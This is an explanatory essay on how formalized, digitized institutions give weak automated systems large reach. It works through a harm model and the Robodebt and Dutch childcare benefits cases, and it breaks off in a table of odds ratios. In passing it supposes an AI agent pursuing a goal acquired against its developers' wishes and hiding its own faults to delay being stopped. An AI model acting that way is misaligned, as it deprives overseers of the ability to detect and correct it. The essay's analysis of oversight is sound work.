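# Do digitized, rule-bound institutions let weak AI systems cause large-scale harm?

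## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make, or largely determine, decisions about people or transactions. Tax offices use it to assess returns, welfare agencies to pay benefits, police forces to fine speeding drivers, and trading firms to send orders to stock exchanges. Most of the programs involved are weak automated systems, meaning that each does one job and could not do another. They include formulas, simple risk scores, trading algorithms and rule engines, which work through a fixed list of if/then rules.

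Weak automated systems have done serious damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients demands for debts that many did not owe. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital came close to bankruptcy within an hour of switching on faulty software. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. One explanation is that the institutions had already changed to accept machine-readable inputs and act on machine-issued results, so even systems with little ability could have large effects. If so, this matters for AI safety, because AI developers' frontier safety policies usually require extra safeguards only once a model is capable enough.

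### One claim, two offices

For example, a warehouse worker whose hours change from month to month might apply for help with rent. In an office where clerks process claims, the worker hands in a form, payslips and a letter. The clerk notices that the March payslip includes back pay, telephones the employer, leaves the back pay out of the calculation and approves the claim. Another clerk might have skipped the call or taken a dislike to the applicant.

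In an office that runs on a rule engine, the worker fills in a web form that has one box for monthly income and none for back pay, or the agency copies the income figure from tax records. The engine compares the figure with a limit. The March figure is over the limit, so the engine issues a refusal with the same legal force as a clerk's.

The two offices differ in formalization, which means turning an institution's work into fixed categories, written rules and digital records, so that a valid input produces a binding result. Formalization and automation often come together, but each can occur without the other. A clerk who must follow a checklist works in a formalized office even without a computer, and a program that drafts notes for a clerk to read automates some work without binding anybody. The rule engine here can compare two numbers, as a pocket calculator can. It can affect the worker's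 rent because the agency's managers decided in advance that its result would count as the agency's decision.

### How officials dropped out of the individual case

Formalization is much older than the computer. The German sociologist Max Weber's *Bureaucracy*, first published in 1921 after his death, describes the modern office as having fixed areas of responsibility, a hierarchy with a right of appeal, written files, trained full-time officials and general rules that a newcomer can learn. The same chapter of Weber's *Economy and Society* (English edition, 1968) compares a developed bureaucracy to a machine and older forms of administration to handwork. Weber thought bureaucracy's great advantage for a market economy was that people could predict what it would do. Officials decided by rule and "without regard for persons".

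Two of Weber's remarks bear on harm. The first is that a bureaucracy is easily "made to work for anybody who knows how to gain control over it", because officials serve the office and owe no personal loyalty to whoever heads it. An occupying army, for example, need only replace the top officials. The second is that a single official is a cog who normally can neither start the mechanism nor stop it; only those at the top can. But the bureaucracy Weber described was still made up of people, who can notice things. He reported that his contemporaries angrily rejected the picture of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and delivers a verdict at the bottom. He also conceded that bureaucracy gets in the way of handling each case on its own merits.

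*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how officials were removed from decisions about individual citizens. It starts with the street-level bureaucracy, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an agency whose staff meet citizens face to face and have real discretion over what they get. The Dutch student grants department was one. Its officials judged whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts. They might give a young woman less than a young man, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

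The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each step it automated forced it to standardize the step before. A template for decision letters requires fixed categories of decision, and fixed categories require fixed kinds of information. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. A decade later applicants began entering their own data, and the agency was connecting its computers to those of the tax authorities and the municipalities. Bovens and Zouridis call the button-pressing stage a screen-level bureaucracy and the end point a system-level bureaucracy, in which nobody handles individual cases and the people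 who design the software are the central figures.

Speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. A police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could once each consider why a driver had been speeding. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras then photographed the number plate, and a central agency's computer turned the data into a fixed fine. Bovens and Zouridis think such changes are easiest where the law already has an if/then form and a centralized agency handles many similar cases. Much of tax and welfare administration fits that description, while teaching and nursing fit it poorly.

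These changes also had benefits. The expert system, as they put it, does not look out of the window to see whether an applicant has come by car. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. So formalization can make decisions more accurate, but a half-automated office may be worse than a manual or fully automated one.

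Discretion moved to the designers, who had to decide what vague words in the law would mean in code. The designers of the student grants system wrote their own interpretation of the travel expense rules into it, and an administrative court later rejected that interpretation. When a designer misreads a rule, the system gets everybody's case wrong, not just the cases one clerk would have handled.

Eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) returned to the subject with newer Dutch cases. In 2014 software decided 77% of claims for child benefit, a general payment to parents that is separate from the childcare benefits in the later scandal. Software also settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people filed each year. The paper likens these simple programs to a Norwegian housing-aid system which, in the legal scholar Jon Bing's words, nobody would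 call "an example of artificial intelligence".

More troubling, the agencies acted on one another's results, usually without checking their substance, and relied on citizens to spot mistakes. A birth registered at the town hall triggered a child benefit application, and the benefit decision set off work on a further, means-tested payment at another agency. Income figures from the tax office went into a national database for others to use. One bad entry could therefore affect several decisions. Even when officials withdrew a decision, some systems could not delete it, and staff could only attach a note that it was wrong.

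### Harari's lawyer

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the best-known argument that digitized, rule-bound institutions give power to AI. *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, by the magazine editor Nathan Gardels, recounts a 2024 interview in which Harari complained that films show an all-purpose machine that has to build its own factories and armies, whereas real AI systems start inside existing institutions. He compared these systems to the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States, who cannot bake a cookie or make a shoe and would be weaker than any lion in the savannah. Inside the American legal system, the same lawyer is "more powerful than all the lions in the world put together", because the lawyer knows which levers to press.

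In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview from the same period, Harari lists the decisions he has in mind: bank loans, job applications, university places and grades, and military targets. He returned to the theme in the 2026 Tanner Lecture at Linacre College, Oxford. The lecture's published description calls AIs "native bureaucrats", able to remember every law and transaction better than a human can. According to the summary in Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, Harari also addressed the objection that a program able to beat everyone at chess is confined to the chessboard and would be useless in a jungle. He replied that human intelligence is confined too, because people depend on surroundings that took millennia to build. He added that people are now building data-rich surroundings that suit AI, much as ancient microbes filled the air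 with oxygen and made it fit for other forms of life.

The reply rebuts the view that a system must be able to cope in every setting before it can matter in one. It doesn't settle how little ability is enough. Harari's lawyer is the best in the country at something hard, and has a licence to practise. A rule engine has no understanding of levers and can pull one only because somebody has connected it. Opposing counsel, a judge and a court of appeal also limit what the lawyer's skill can achieve, whereas the worker with the back pay may face only a form and a letter. The analogy therefore supports the view that narrow skill can carry great power in the right setting. It doesn't show that hardly any skill can do so, and that claim needs cases to support it.

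In 2024 Harari called the AI systems of the time "idiots" outside their narrow fields. That is no longer true of the leading models in 2026, but it still describes most of the software that decides on benefits and fines.

### A lower threshold, or only a larger harm

The claim that formalization makes AI more dangerous can mean either that it lets weaker systems do harm they could not do before, or that it increases the harm done by any system that does harm.

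Capability is what a system can do under good conditions, regardless of what people have permitted it to do or connected it to. The harm threshold is the least capability with which a system can cause harm above a stated size in a given setting. In the office that runs on clerks, a program could get the warehouse worker's claim wrongly refused only by misleading a clerk, say with a convincing letter from a made-up employer. To do that, it would have to write well and know something about how the office works. In the office with the rule engine, one wrong number in the income field is enough, so a program that can only do arithmetic could cause the same harm, and the harm threshold is lower. If the same wrong number then spoils a thousand claims instead of ten, the harm is also larger, but that is a separate change from the drop in the threshold.

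Let H(c, f) be the harm that a system of capability c does in an institution with degree of formalization f. The harm threshold for a harm of size X is the smallest c at which H(c, f) ≥ X. If more formalization raises H at every level of capability, the threshold for a given X cannot rise, and it may fall. But a lower threshold does not imply more harm at every level of capability. Formalization might let a simple formula do harm that used to require a person, while constraining a very capable system, which would find fewer officials to persuade and would leave a record of every transaction.

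A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in a policy or law, at which extra safeguards are required. It changes only when someone revises it, whereas a harm threshold depends on a system and its surroundings and can shift when an agency rewrites its web form. If formalization multiplies the harm of every system by the same factor, and more capable systems were already more dangerous, then a capability threshold still ranks systems correctly and the only question is whether it is set too high. But if formalization has lowered the harm threshold to the level of a spreadsheet, no capability threshold that anyone would seriously propose will be low enough to cover one. The stated size of the harm matters here, because a spreadsheet that can wrongly bill a million people may still be unable to kill many of them.

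### Error and goal pursuit

A rule engine has no goal. When it wrongly refuses a claim, it does harm by error, meaning that the software or the rule inside it gives a result it should not have given. An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks through software tools and accounts. It can make errors too, but it can also do harm while pursuing a goal, whether a criminal set that goal or the agent acquired it in training against its developers' wishes.

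As AI systems become more capable, harm from error should shrink because they make fewer mistakes, but harm from a bad goal should grow because they are better at achieving it. Harari's lawyer pursues a client's goal with great skill, whereas the software behind Robodebt and at Knight Capital had no goal. Evidence from cases like those two can show how far an institution will act on a bad output, but not what a capable system with a bad goal would do with the same access. Inferring the second from the first requires a further argument.

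### A model of the harm

For harm by error, a rough model has five terms:

harm = decisions per day × days until stopped × share wrong × loss per wrong decision × share not corrected

Capability and formalization act on different parts of it.

| Term | More capability | More formalization |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | Little effect on routine cases; a rule engine is already fast | Raises it, because digital inputs need no clerk |
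| Days until stopped | Can shorten it, if the system reports its own faults | Can lengthen it, because no official sees the cases |
| Share wrong | Lowers it | Lowers it where the categories fit the facts, raises it where they don't |
| Loss per wrong decision | Little direct effect | Can raise it, because results bind and other agencies reuse them |
| Share not corrected | Can lower it, if the system handles objections well | Raises it where staff lose the power of override |

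Override is a human official's power to replace a system's result in an individual case. The table is based on the assumption that the system only makes mistakes. A system that pursues a bad goal might hide its faults, which would increase the number of days until it is stopped, and might target the decisions where the loss is greatest.

In a hypothetical office, clerks make 200 decisions a day and get 5% of them, or ten, wrong. Colleagues or applicants catch half of the errors, and each of the other five costs somebody $1,000, so the office does $5,000 of harm a day. If an AI system makes 20,000 decisions a day with the same 5% error rate and no checks, all 1,000 errors go uncaught and the harm is $1 million a day. The harm is 200 times as large although accuracy is unchanged. The higher volume accounts for a factor of 100 and the lost checks for a factor of 2.

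To bring the harm back to $5,000 a day by accuracy alone, the system would have to cut its error rate from 5% to 0.025%, or five mistakes in 20,000 decisions. Stopping it sooner would work just as well. If the clerks' mistake would have run for 30 days, somebody would have to notice and halt the system's mistake in about three and a half hours. Whether anybody can do so depends largely on who has the authority, which was Weber's point about the cog. Harari doubts that an off switch will help much once AI is everywhere. He told Gardels that people can shut down a malfunction in one company or one model, but that nobody can switch off all the world's hospitals, schools and armies.

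How much of the system's $1 million in daily harm is due to automation depends on whether the agency would have made the same decisions without it. The clerks do $25 of harm per decision and the system does $50, so automation only doubles the harm for the same caseload. If the agency had to decide 20,000 claims a day anyway and would otherwise have hired 100 times as many clerks, those clerks would have done $500,000 of harm a day, and automation added the other $500,000. If the agency would never have made most of those decisions by hand, because the labour would have cost more than it brought in, automation caused nearly all of the $1 million. Which case applies depends on the agency's budget and intentions, which can't be determined from the software.

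Putting a rule into software can make large-scale harm more likely even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose that each of 100 clerks has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule, independently of the others. About five will misread it, and the chance that more than half do is negligible. If the rule is instead put into one program, whose designer has the same 5% chance of misreading it, the expected share of wrong decisions is still 5%, but there is a 95% chance that none of the decisions under the rule are wrong and a 5% chance that all of them are. The standard deviation of the share rises from about 2 percentage points to about 22. If the designer does misread the rule, the invented system does $20 million of harm a day. A harm threshold concerns harm above a stated size, so this spread can matter more than the average.

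The model is crude. It multiplies the terms as if they were independent, but a thousand wrong letters a day should bring complaints sooner than ten would. It counts a $1,000 loss the same for a rich household as for one that can't pay the rent. It also assumes that one decision doesn't affect the next, which is false in a market where trading programs react to one another's orders. The model can help identify which term contributed most to the harm, but it shouldn't be used for forecasting.

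### Three tests

Three questions can be put to any case of harm that involves a weak automated system:

1. Did the institution's interface give the system its reach?
2. Would the institution have done similar harm without automation?
3. Would a more capable system have done less?

The interface is the channel through which an institution takes in data or orders and issues binding results. It gave the AI system its reach if the same program could not have hurt anyone without access to that channel, and if no official had to approve each result before it took effect. The answer is less clear where officials read the output, believed it and chose to act on it, because they might have done the same if the information had come in a memo.

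Asking what would have happened without automation helps avoid blaming software for harm caused by a policy. An agency that has decided to recover money harshly can do so with clerks. The best evidence usually comes from comparing an automated agency with the same agency before it automated, or with staff applying the same rule. Such comparisons rarely isolate the effect of automation, because agencies tend to automate and change the policy at the same time, as the Dutch did with student grants in 1986 and speeding fines in 1990. Often it will be fair to attribute part of the harm to automation, as in the example with the extra clerks.

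A case most strongly supports the idea that formalization lowers the harm threshold if the interface gave the software its reach and the institution would have done much less damage by hand. For rules triggered by capability, the most important question is whether a more capable system would have done less damage, and it is easy to get wrong. Greater capability helps when the software itself made the error, for example by misreading data, but much less when it correctly applied a bad rule. Bovens and Zouridis give an example from the speeding fines. Under the old system, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might get the fine reduced. Under the new one, the law did not allow a reduction, and the collection agency had no means of making one. Even if a far more capable program had understood the driver's letter, the driver would still have owed the full fine.

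## Using existing records in place of checking the facts: Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019. It was meant to find people who had earned more than they reported while on welfare benefits, and to recover the overpaid benefits. Its central calculation was a division. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme through its benefits agency, Centrelink, while a separate Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for benefits policy and law. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. In the overview of its final report, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

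### What staff used to check

DHS had compared its files with tax records for years before Robodebt. Australian employers tell the tax office what they paid each worker over the year, while people on benefits report their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight. Staff treated a gap between the two as a reason to look at the file. Each year they selected about 20,000 files with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation and, if there wasn't, required the employer to give more detailed pay information. The department could raise a debt only after these checks. The officer did the same job as the clerk in the hypothetical rent office who telephoned the employer about the back pay.

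Robodebt kept the matching and dropped most of what came after it.

| Step | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Match tax and welfare records | Software lists the gaps; staff pick about 20,000 files a year | Software lists the gaps; DHS plans to pursue 866,857 of them from three tax years |
| Look for an explanation | An officer reads the file and contacts the recipient | An automatic letter tells the recipient to explain the gap online |
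| Establish fortnightly earnings | An officer requires the employer to supply details | The recipient has to find payslips or bank statements |
| Average the annual figure | Staff do this in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Software does this whenever it has no accepted answer |
| Raise the debt | An officer decides whether a debt exists | Software issues the demand, sometimes with a 10% penalty |

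DHS then collected the money by cutting current recipients' benefits or by arranging repayments with former recipients. If former recipients didn't respond, DHS could use private debt collectors and seize their tax refunds.

### Dividing a year by 26

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight, as Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The tax office had only income totals for longer periods. Robodebt's software divided each total evenly among the fortnights in which the employer said the person had worked, a method known as income averaging. Employers didn't have to give dates more exact than the tax year, so the software often spread a few months' pay over all 26 fortnights of the year.

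Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights while off benefits, loses the job, and then earns nothing for 13 fortnights on benefits. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The person correctly reports zero to Centrelink. The two records now differ by A$26,000 although nobody has made a mistake. Averaging turns the A$26,000 into A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the result is:

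supposed overpayment per fortnight = 0.50 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450

false debt = 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

A 10% penalty would bring the demand to A$6,435. The true debt is zero.

The actual rule was harsher. In 2012–13 a single adult on Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment benefit, could earn A$62 a fortnight without losing any benefit. Each dollar between A$62 and A$250 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above that by 60 cents. In March 2014 the government raised the lower limit to A$100. Ignoring credits that let some people earn more, a supposed income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have cut the payment by A$544 under the older limits and A$525 under the newer ones. A single adult's whole payment was only about A$500, so the false debt would have been nearly everything the person had received, or roughly A$6,500.

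If the employer had given exact dates, the software would have put A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest, and would not have produced a false debt. But exact dates don't help someone whose hours vary within a job. Averaging can also understate a real debt. Under the simplified rule, a person who is on benefits all year, earns A$400 every second fortnight and reports none of it owes A$1,950. Averaging those earnings to A$200 a fortnight gives a debt of A$1,300.

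Few recipients with earnings had an income steady enough for averaging to work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government records for the Commission and summarised the results in The Conversation. Among recipients who had earnings, the share with a stable income over the tax year was under 3% for youth payments, around 5% for Newstart and the student payment Austudy, and 5% to 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of the others had periods in which their income differed from their own average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

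Many people also received Newstart for only part of the year. About 783,000 people were on it at the start of the 2015–16 tax year, and about 500,000 joined and 325,000 left during the year. The two sets of records could differ for anyone who had worked before joining or after leaving, even if they had reported everything correctly. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then claimed Austudy for the second half, much like the person in the example.

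These figures don't show what share of the debts were wrong, because a person with uneven earnings might still have owed something. The Commission could not say how many did. But the method's central assumption held for at most one earner in ten, so the method was a poor basis for billing people.

### The recipient had to disprove the figure

The first letter told recipients that the tax office's information differed from what they had told Centrelink. If they didn't confirm or update the information by a deadline, Centrelink would rely on the tax office's figure. DHS had legal powers to get pay details from employers, but it largely stopped using them and left recipients, who had no such powers, to get the details themselves.

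Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people would get in touch. DHS wrote to former recipients at addresses that could be years old, or through online accounts they might no longer check. According to the Commission, the designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients didn't want a former boss to learn they had been on welfare.

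People who responded could be harmed as much as those who didn't. The website showed an employer's name and a total for the period, and asked whether the information was right. It often was, so people confirmed it. Nobody had warned them that the software would then average the total and bill them. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, which made it hard to challenge.

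### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The last stage of a limited release in 2016 involved about 1,000 people. From September, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week, so each week it opened as many cases as its officers had once reviewed in a year. It could do this because sending a letter took far less work than reviewing a case. The people who received the letters now had to do the rest, but the online system worked so badly that DHS had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

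The system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name was written in two different ways. DHS had not tested the screens with users before the launch.

By Christmas 2016, newspapers were reporting on families who couldn't pay and on people who first heard of a debt from a debt collector. Murphy later read objections from class action members who described hardship, shame at being branded welfare cheats, suicidal thoughts and, in some cases, the suicide of a relative. Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick took their own lives after receiving Robodebt notices, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). A second Federal Court judge, Jonathan Beach, wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that many deaths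 connected with a Robodebt had been documented.

### Five years of warnings

The first warnings came before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at DSS advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that DSS thought new legislation would be needed. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change, and Cabinet approved the scheme.

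Eleven years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while the Cabinet submission was being prepared. The investigators made a similar finding against Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, for intentionally misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. They cleared the other four people whom the Royal Commission had referred to them, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

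The Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, had begun an investigation after the public outcry. DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system had technical problems but produced accurate debts from the available information. This was true as worded, but the available information consisted of annual figures. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

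By 30 May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 cases brought by recipients. DHS disagreed with these rulings but didn't appeal, though an appeal could have settled the question for everybody. It corrected the individual cases as the tribunal directed but kept the averaging rule in its software. The tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't easily learn of them.

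In August 2018 an outside law firm told DSS in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. DSS did not have the draft finalised or act on it. When a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, DHS recalculated her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. Eight days later, in Amato's case, it formally conceded that such a debt was invalid.

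In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought "a stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had not had. The lawyers used them to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, alleging that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted beyond their powers. Beach thought this claim was strongest for the period from 2017 onwards. The parties settled, so no court has ruled on it.

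### How many people and how much money

Published totals for Robodebt differ mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 866,857 | Gaps in the records that DHS first planned to pursue; these are cases, not people |
| About 648,000 people | Everyone in the 2021 class action |
| About 433,000 people, at least A$1.763 billion | Debts that the government had based wholly or partly on averaging and later withdrew |
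| About 381,000 people, about A$751 million | The part of those debts that the government had collected and promised to refund |
| A$112 million | The 2021 settlement, including legal costs |
| Up to A$548.5 million | The further settlement approved in 2026, including costs |

The class action had more members than the 433,000 people with averaged debts because it also included people who had answered a Robodebt letter with payslips and whose debts DHS had then calculated properly. About 202,000 members got nothing from the 2021 settlement. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary (2021), another 13,000 or so had paid more than they turned out to owe. Adding those two groups to the 433,000 gives 648,000, so the 433,000 seems to leave out people whose averaged debts were later recalculated.

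The Royal Commission gave slightly different figures, A$1.751 billion for the debts and A$746 million for the refunds, and the Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* put the debts at A$1.73 billion. The refunds are part of the debt total and shouldn't be added to it. The A$1.763 billion, about A$4,070 per person, is what the government demanded without a legal basis. It may include some genuine overpayments, which people did owe, but nobody will now calculate them.

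The often-quoted total cost of more than A$2.4 billion matches the sum of the A$1.763 billion in debts and the two settlements. But the government never collected about A$1 billion of those debts, so withdrawing that portion cost it no cash. Refunds and settlements together come to at most A$1.41 billion, and A$751 million of that was the recipients' own money. The government had expected the measure to save A$1.1 billion on reviews of the first three tax years alone.

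Beach approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. A litigation funder receives A$35 million of the compensation. If all of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants qualified, the rest would average about A$3,500 each. People from whom the government collected money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, and most others with an averaged debt can take A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Close relatives of people who died can claim if the debt materially contributed to the death and they became mentally ill as a result. According to Services Australia's page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments should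 arrive by March 2027 and the first individually assessed ones in mid-2028, more than eight years after averaging stopped.

### What gave a division its reach

The software got nearly all of its reach from the institution's interface. Dividing A$26,000 by 26 is harmless by itself, but the result became dangerous because DHS let it trigger a demand, put the burden of proof on the recipient, and connected the demand to benefit payments and tax refunds. The software only had to match two records and do simple arithmetic, so the harm threshold was about as low as it can be.

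The debts had no legal force, but in practice they bound people. The written rule required actual fortnightly income, and the software applied a different rule that DHS had found more convenient. This differs from the usual picture of formalization, in which an office follows its written rules too closely. Recipients could seldom tell which rule had been used. Even Whiteford, who wrote about the problem in 2017, thought at the time that Centrelink couldn't possibly be averaging income in this way. An expert could have found the averaging by reading one line of the software's rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

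In 2015 DHS ran a version of the scheme in which staff handled the cases but still treated the tax figure as proof of a debt when nobody replied. Some critics argue that Robodebt was not a failure of technology at all, but automation made it possible to apply the same rule to hundreds of thousands of people. Beach added that automated systems magnify moral hazard, because ministers and departments can take large risks with them while insulated from the consequences. He expected the risks from generative AI to be at least as great.

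### A better model with the same annual total

A more capable system would have done little better with the same data. Two people could each earn A$26,000 in a year, spend 13 of its 26 fortnights on benefits, and report no earnings. One who earned A$1,000 every fortnight would owe A$5,850, while one who earned A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights off benefits would owe nothing. A system that sees only the annual total has to give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

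DHS did hold other clues, such as the dates people started and stopped receiving benefits. A good model could have inferred that a person who claimed nothing for six months had probably been working then. That would have removed many false debts, including the one in the example. For people with irregular work, the result would still have been a guess, and the law required evidence. A model might also have flagged averaging as unsound, but DSS's lawyers had already done so in 2014.

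A more capable system would have helped more if DHS had also changed what the system was allowed to do. Better software would have avoided the deleted income and the double-counted jobs. An AI agent of 2026 could read payslips, write to employers and compare their replies with the file, which might make the old checks cheap enough to run on far more than 20,000 files a year. It would need permission to demand records from employers, and the department would have to wait for the answers before sending a bill. The Commission thought that earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the overpayments, so an accurate system might have found much less money than the savings forecast on which ministers had approved the scheme.

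## Strict rules and risk scores: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt's software calculated a debt and sent the demand. In the Netherlands, software gave childcare allowance claims a risk score, but officials decided whether a parent had to repay. They also ran large fraud investigations of their own. For years they demanded sums that many of the wrongly accused parents could not pay. The scandal became public in 2018, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

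### An unpaid €180 and a debt of €11,520

The Netherlands introduced the allowance in 2005 for parents who work or study and use registered childcare. About 583,000 households received it in 2020, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The state repays up to 96% of the costs for parents on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes, and parents pay the rest, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a study of the risk scoring.

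The benefits office, a branch of the tax office, pays the allowance in advance and works out the final amount afterwards. A parent whose income rose during the year has to return some of it. But a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete parental contribution, was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid and stop further payments. Under the strict reading of the law, a parent who couldn't prove they had paid all the costs had no right to any allowance.

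Suppose a childminder charges €12,000 for a year. A parent on a low income gets a 96% advance, or €11,520, and should add €480. Money runs short in December and the parent adds only €300, so the childminder has received €11,820 and €180 is missing. If the parent keeps the allowance on the costs actually paid, the sum is:

entitlement = 0.96 × €11,820 = €11,347.20

repayment = €11,520 − €11,347.20 = €172.80

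Under the strict reading, the entitlement is zero and the parent owes €11,520, about 67 times as much. Nearly all of that money has already gone to the childminder. A high earner with the same bill and the same €180 missing would have received about €4,000 and would have to repay all of it. The rule therefore created the largest debts for the poorest families.

In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the Dutch government, abandoned this reading. It ruled that parents who had paid part of the costs could be entitled to part of the allowance, and that the benefits office had to consider whether reclaiming an allowance was proportionate. Parliament had not changed the law, so the strict rule had been an interpretation that judges and officials could have dropped earlier.

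### What the risk model measured

In 2013 the benefits office introduced a risk classification model to choose which new claims, and which changes to existing claims, an official should examine. It contained several dozen risk factors. A claim that met a factor collected a number of points, and the total was its score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is 1 if the claim meets the factor and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the number of points for that factor. The developers built the model by comparing past claims the office had classed as correct with those it had classed as incorrect. The more a new claim resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The model also had self-learning elements, which adjusted it automatically as new results came in.

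The office approved low-scoring claims automatically. It sent the highest-scoring claims to an official for review and, according to Amnesty International, immediately suspended the payments. The official could ask for more evidence or label the parent a fraudster, but did not learn why the claim had scored highly. Parents who asked which document was missing or wrong often got no answer.

The model's target was incorrect claims, a much wider category than fraud. The parent who was €180 short had an incorrect claim. A model built on past files can also be wrong about who makes mistakes, because an office finds mistakes only in the files it checks. If officials have checked immigrants more often, the records will contain more mistakes by immigrants, and a model built on those records can send officials still more immigrants' files.

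The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship and the age of their citizen service number, which can reveal that somebody moved to the country as an adult. Suppose a Dutch parent and a foreign parent each score 40 points on all the other factors, lacking Dutch citizenship adds 5, and the lowest score in the batch sent to officials is 43. Only the foreign parent's claim is reviewed. The Dutch government told Amnesty that a yes/no question about citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, such as Ghanaian and German, but in this example citizenship alone determines who loses their payments.

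### Investigations that officials started themselves

Officials also chose families without using the model. A team known by its Dutch initials, CAF, looked for intermediaries, such as childminding agencies, that might be helping parents to cheat. When the team suspected an agency, officials stopped the allowance for the agency's customers as a group and demanded extensive records from each. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one such case as disproportionately harsh.

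Other searches started from nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. They made this decision without an algorithm, treating shared nationality as a possible sign of organised fraud, and found the applicants by querying a database and putting the results in a spreadsheet. The search still depended on formalized records, since an office with paper files could hardly have picked out every Ghanaian applicant.

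The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared how often each process affected parents of foreign descent and parents of Dutch descent, and described the results in an article for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The institute used odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of selection by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Process | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
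|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection of high allowances with high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF group investigations | 16.10 | None; the programme ended in 2018 |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Tax office's fraud blacklist (estimate) | 5.25 | 3.90 |

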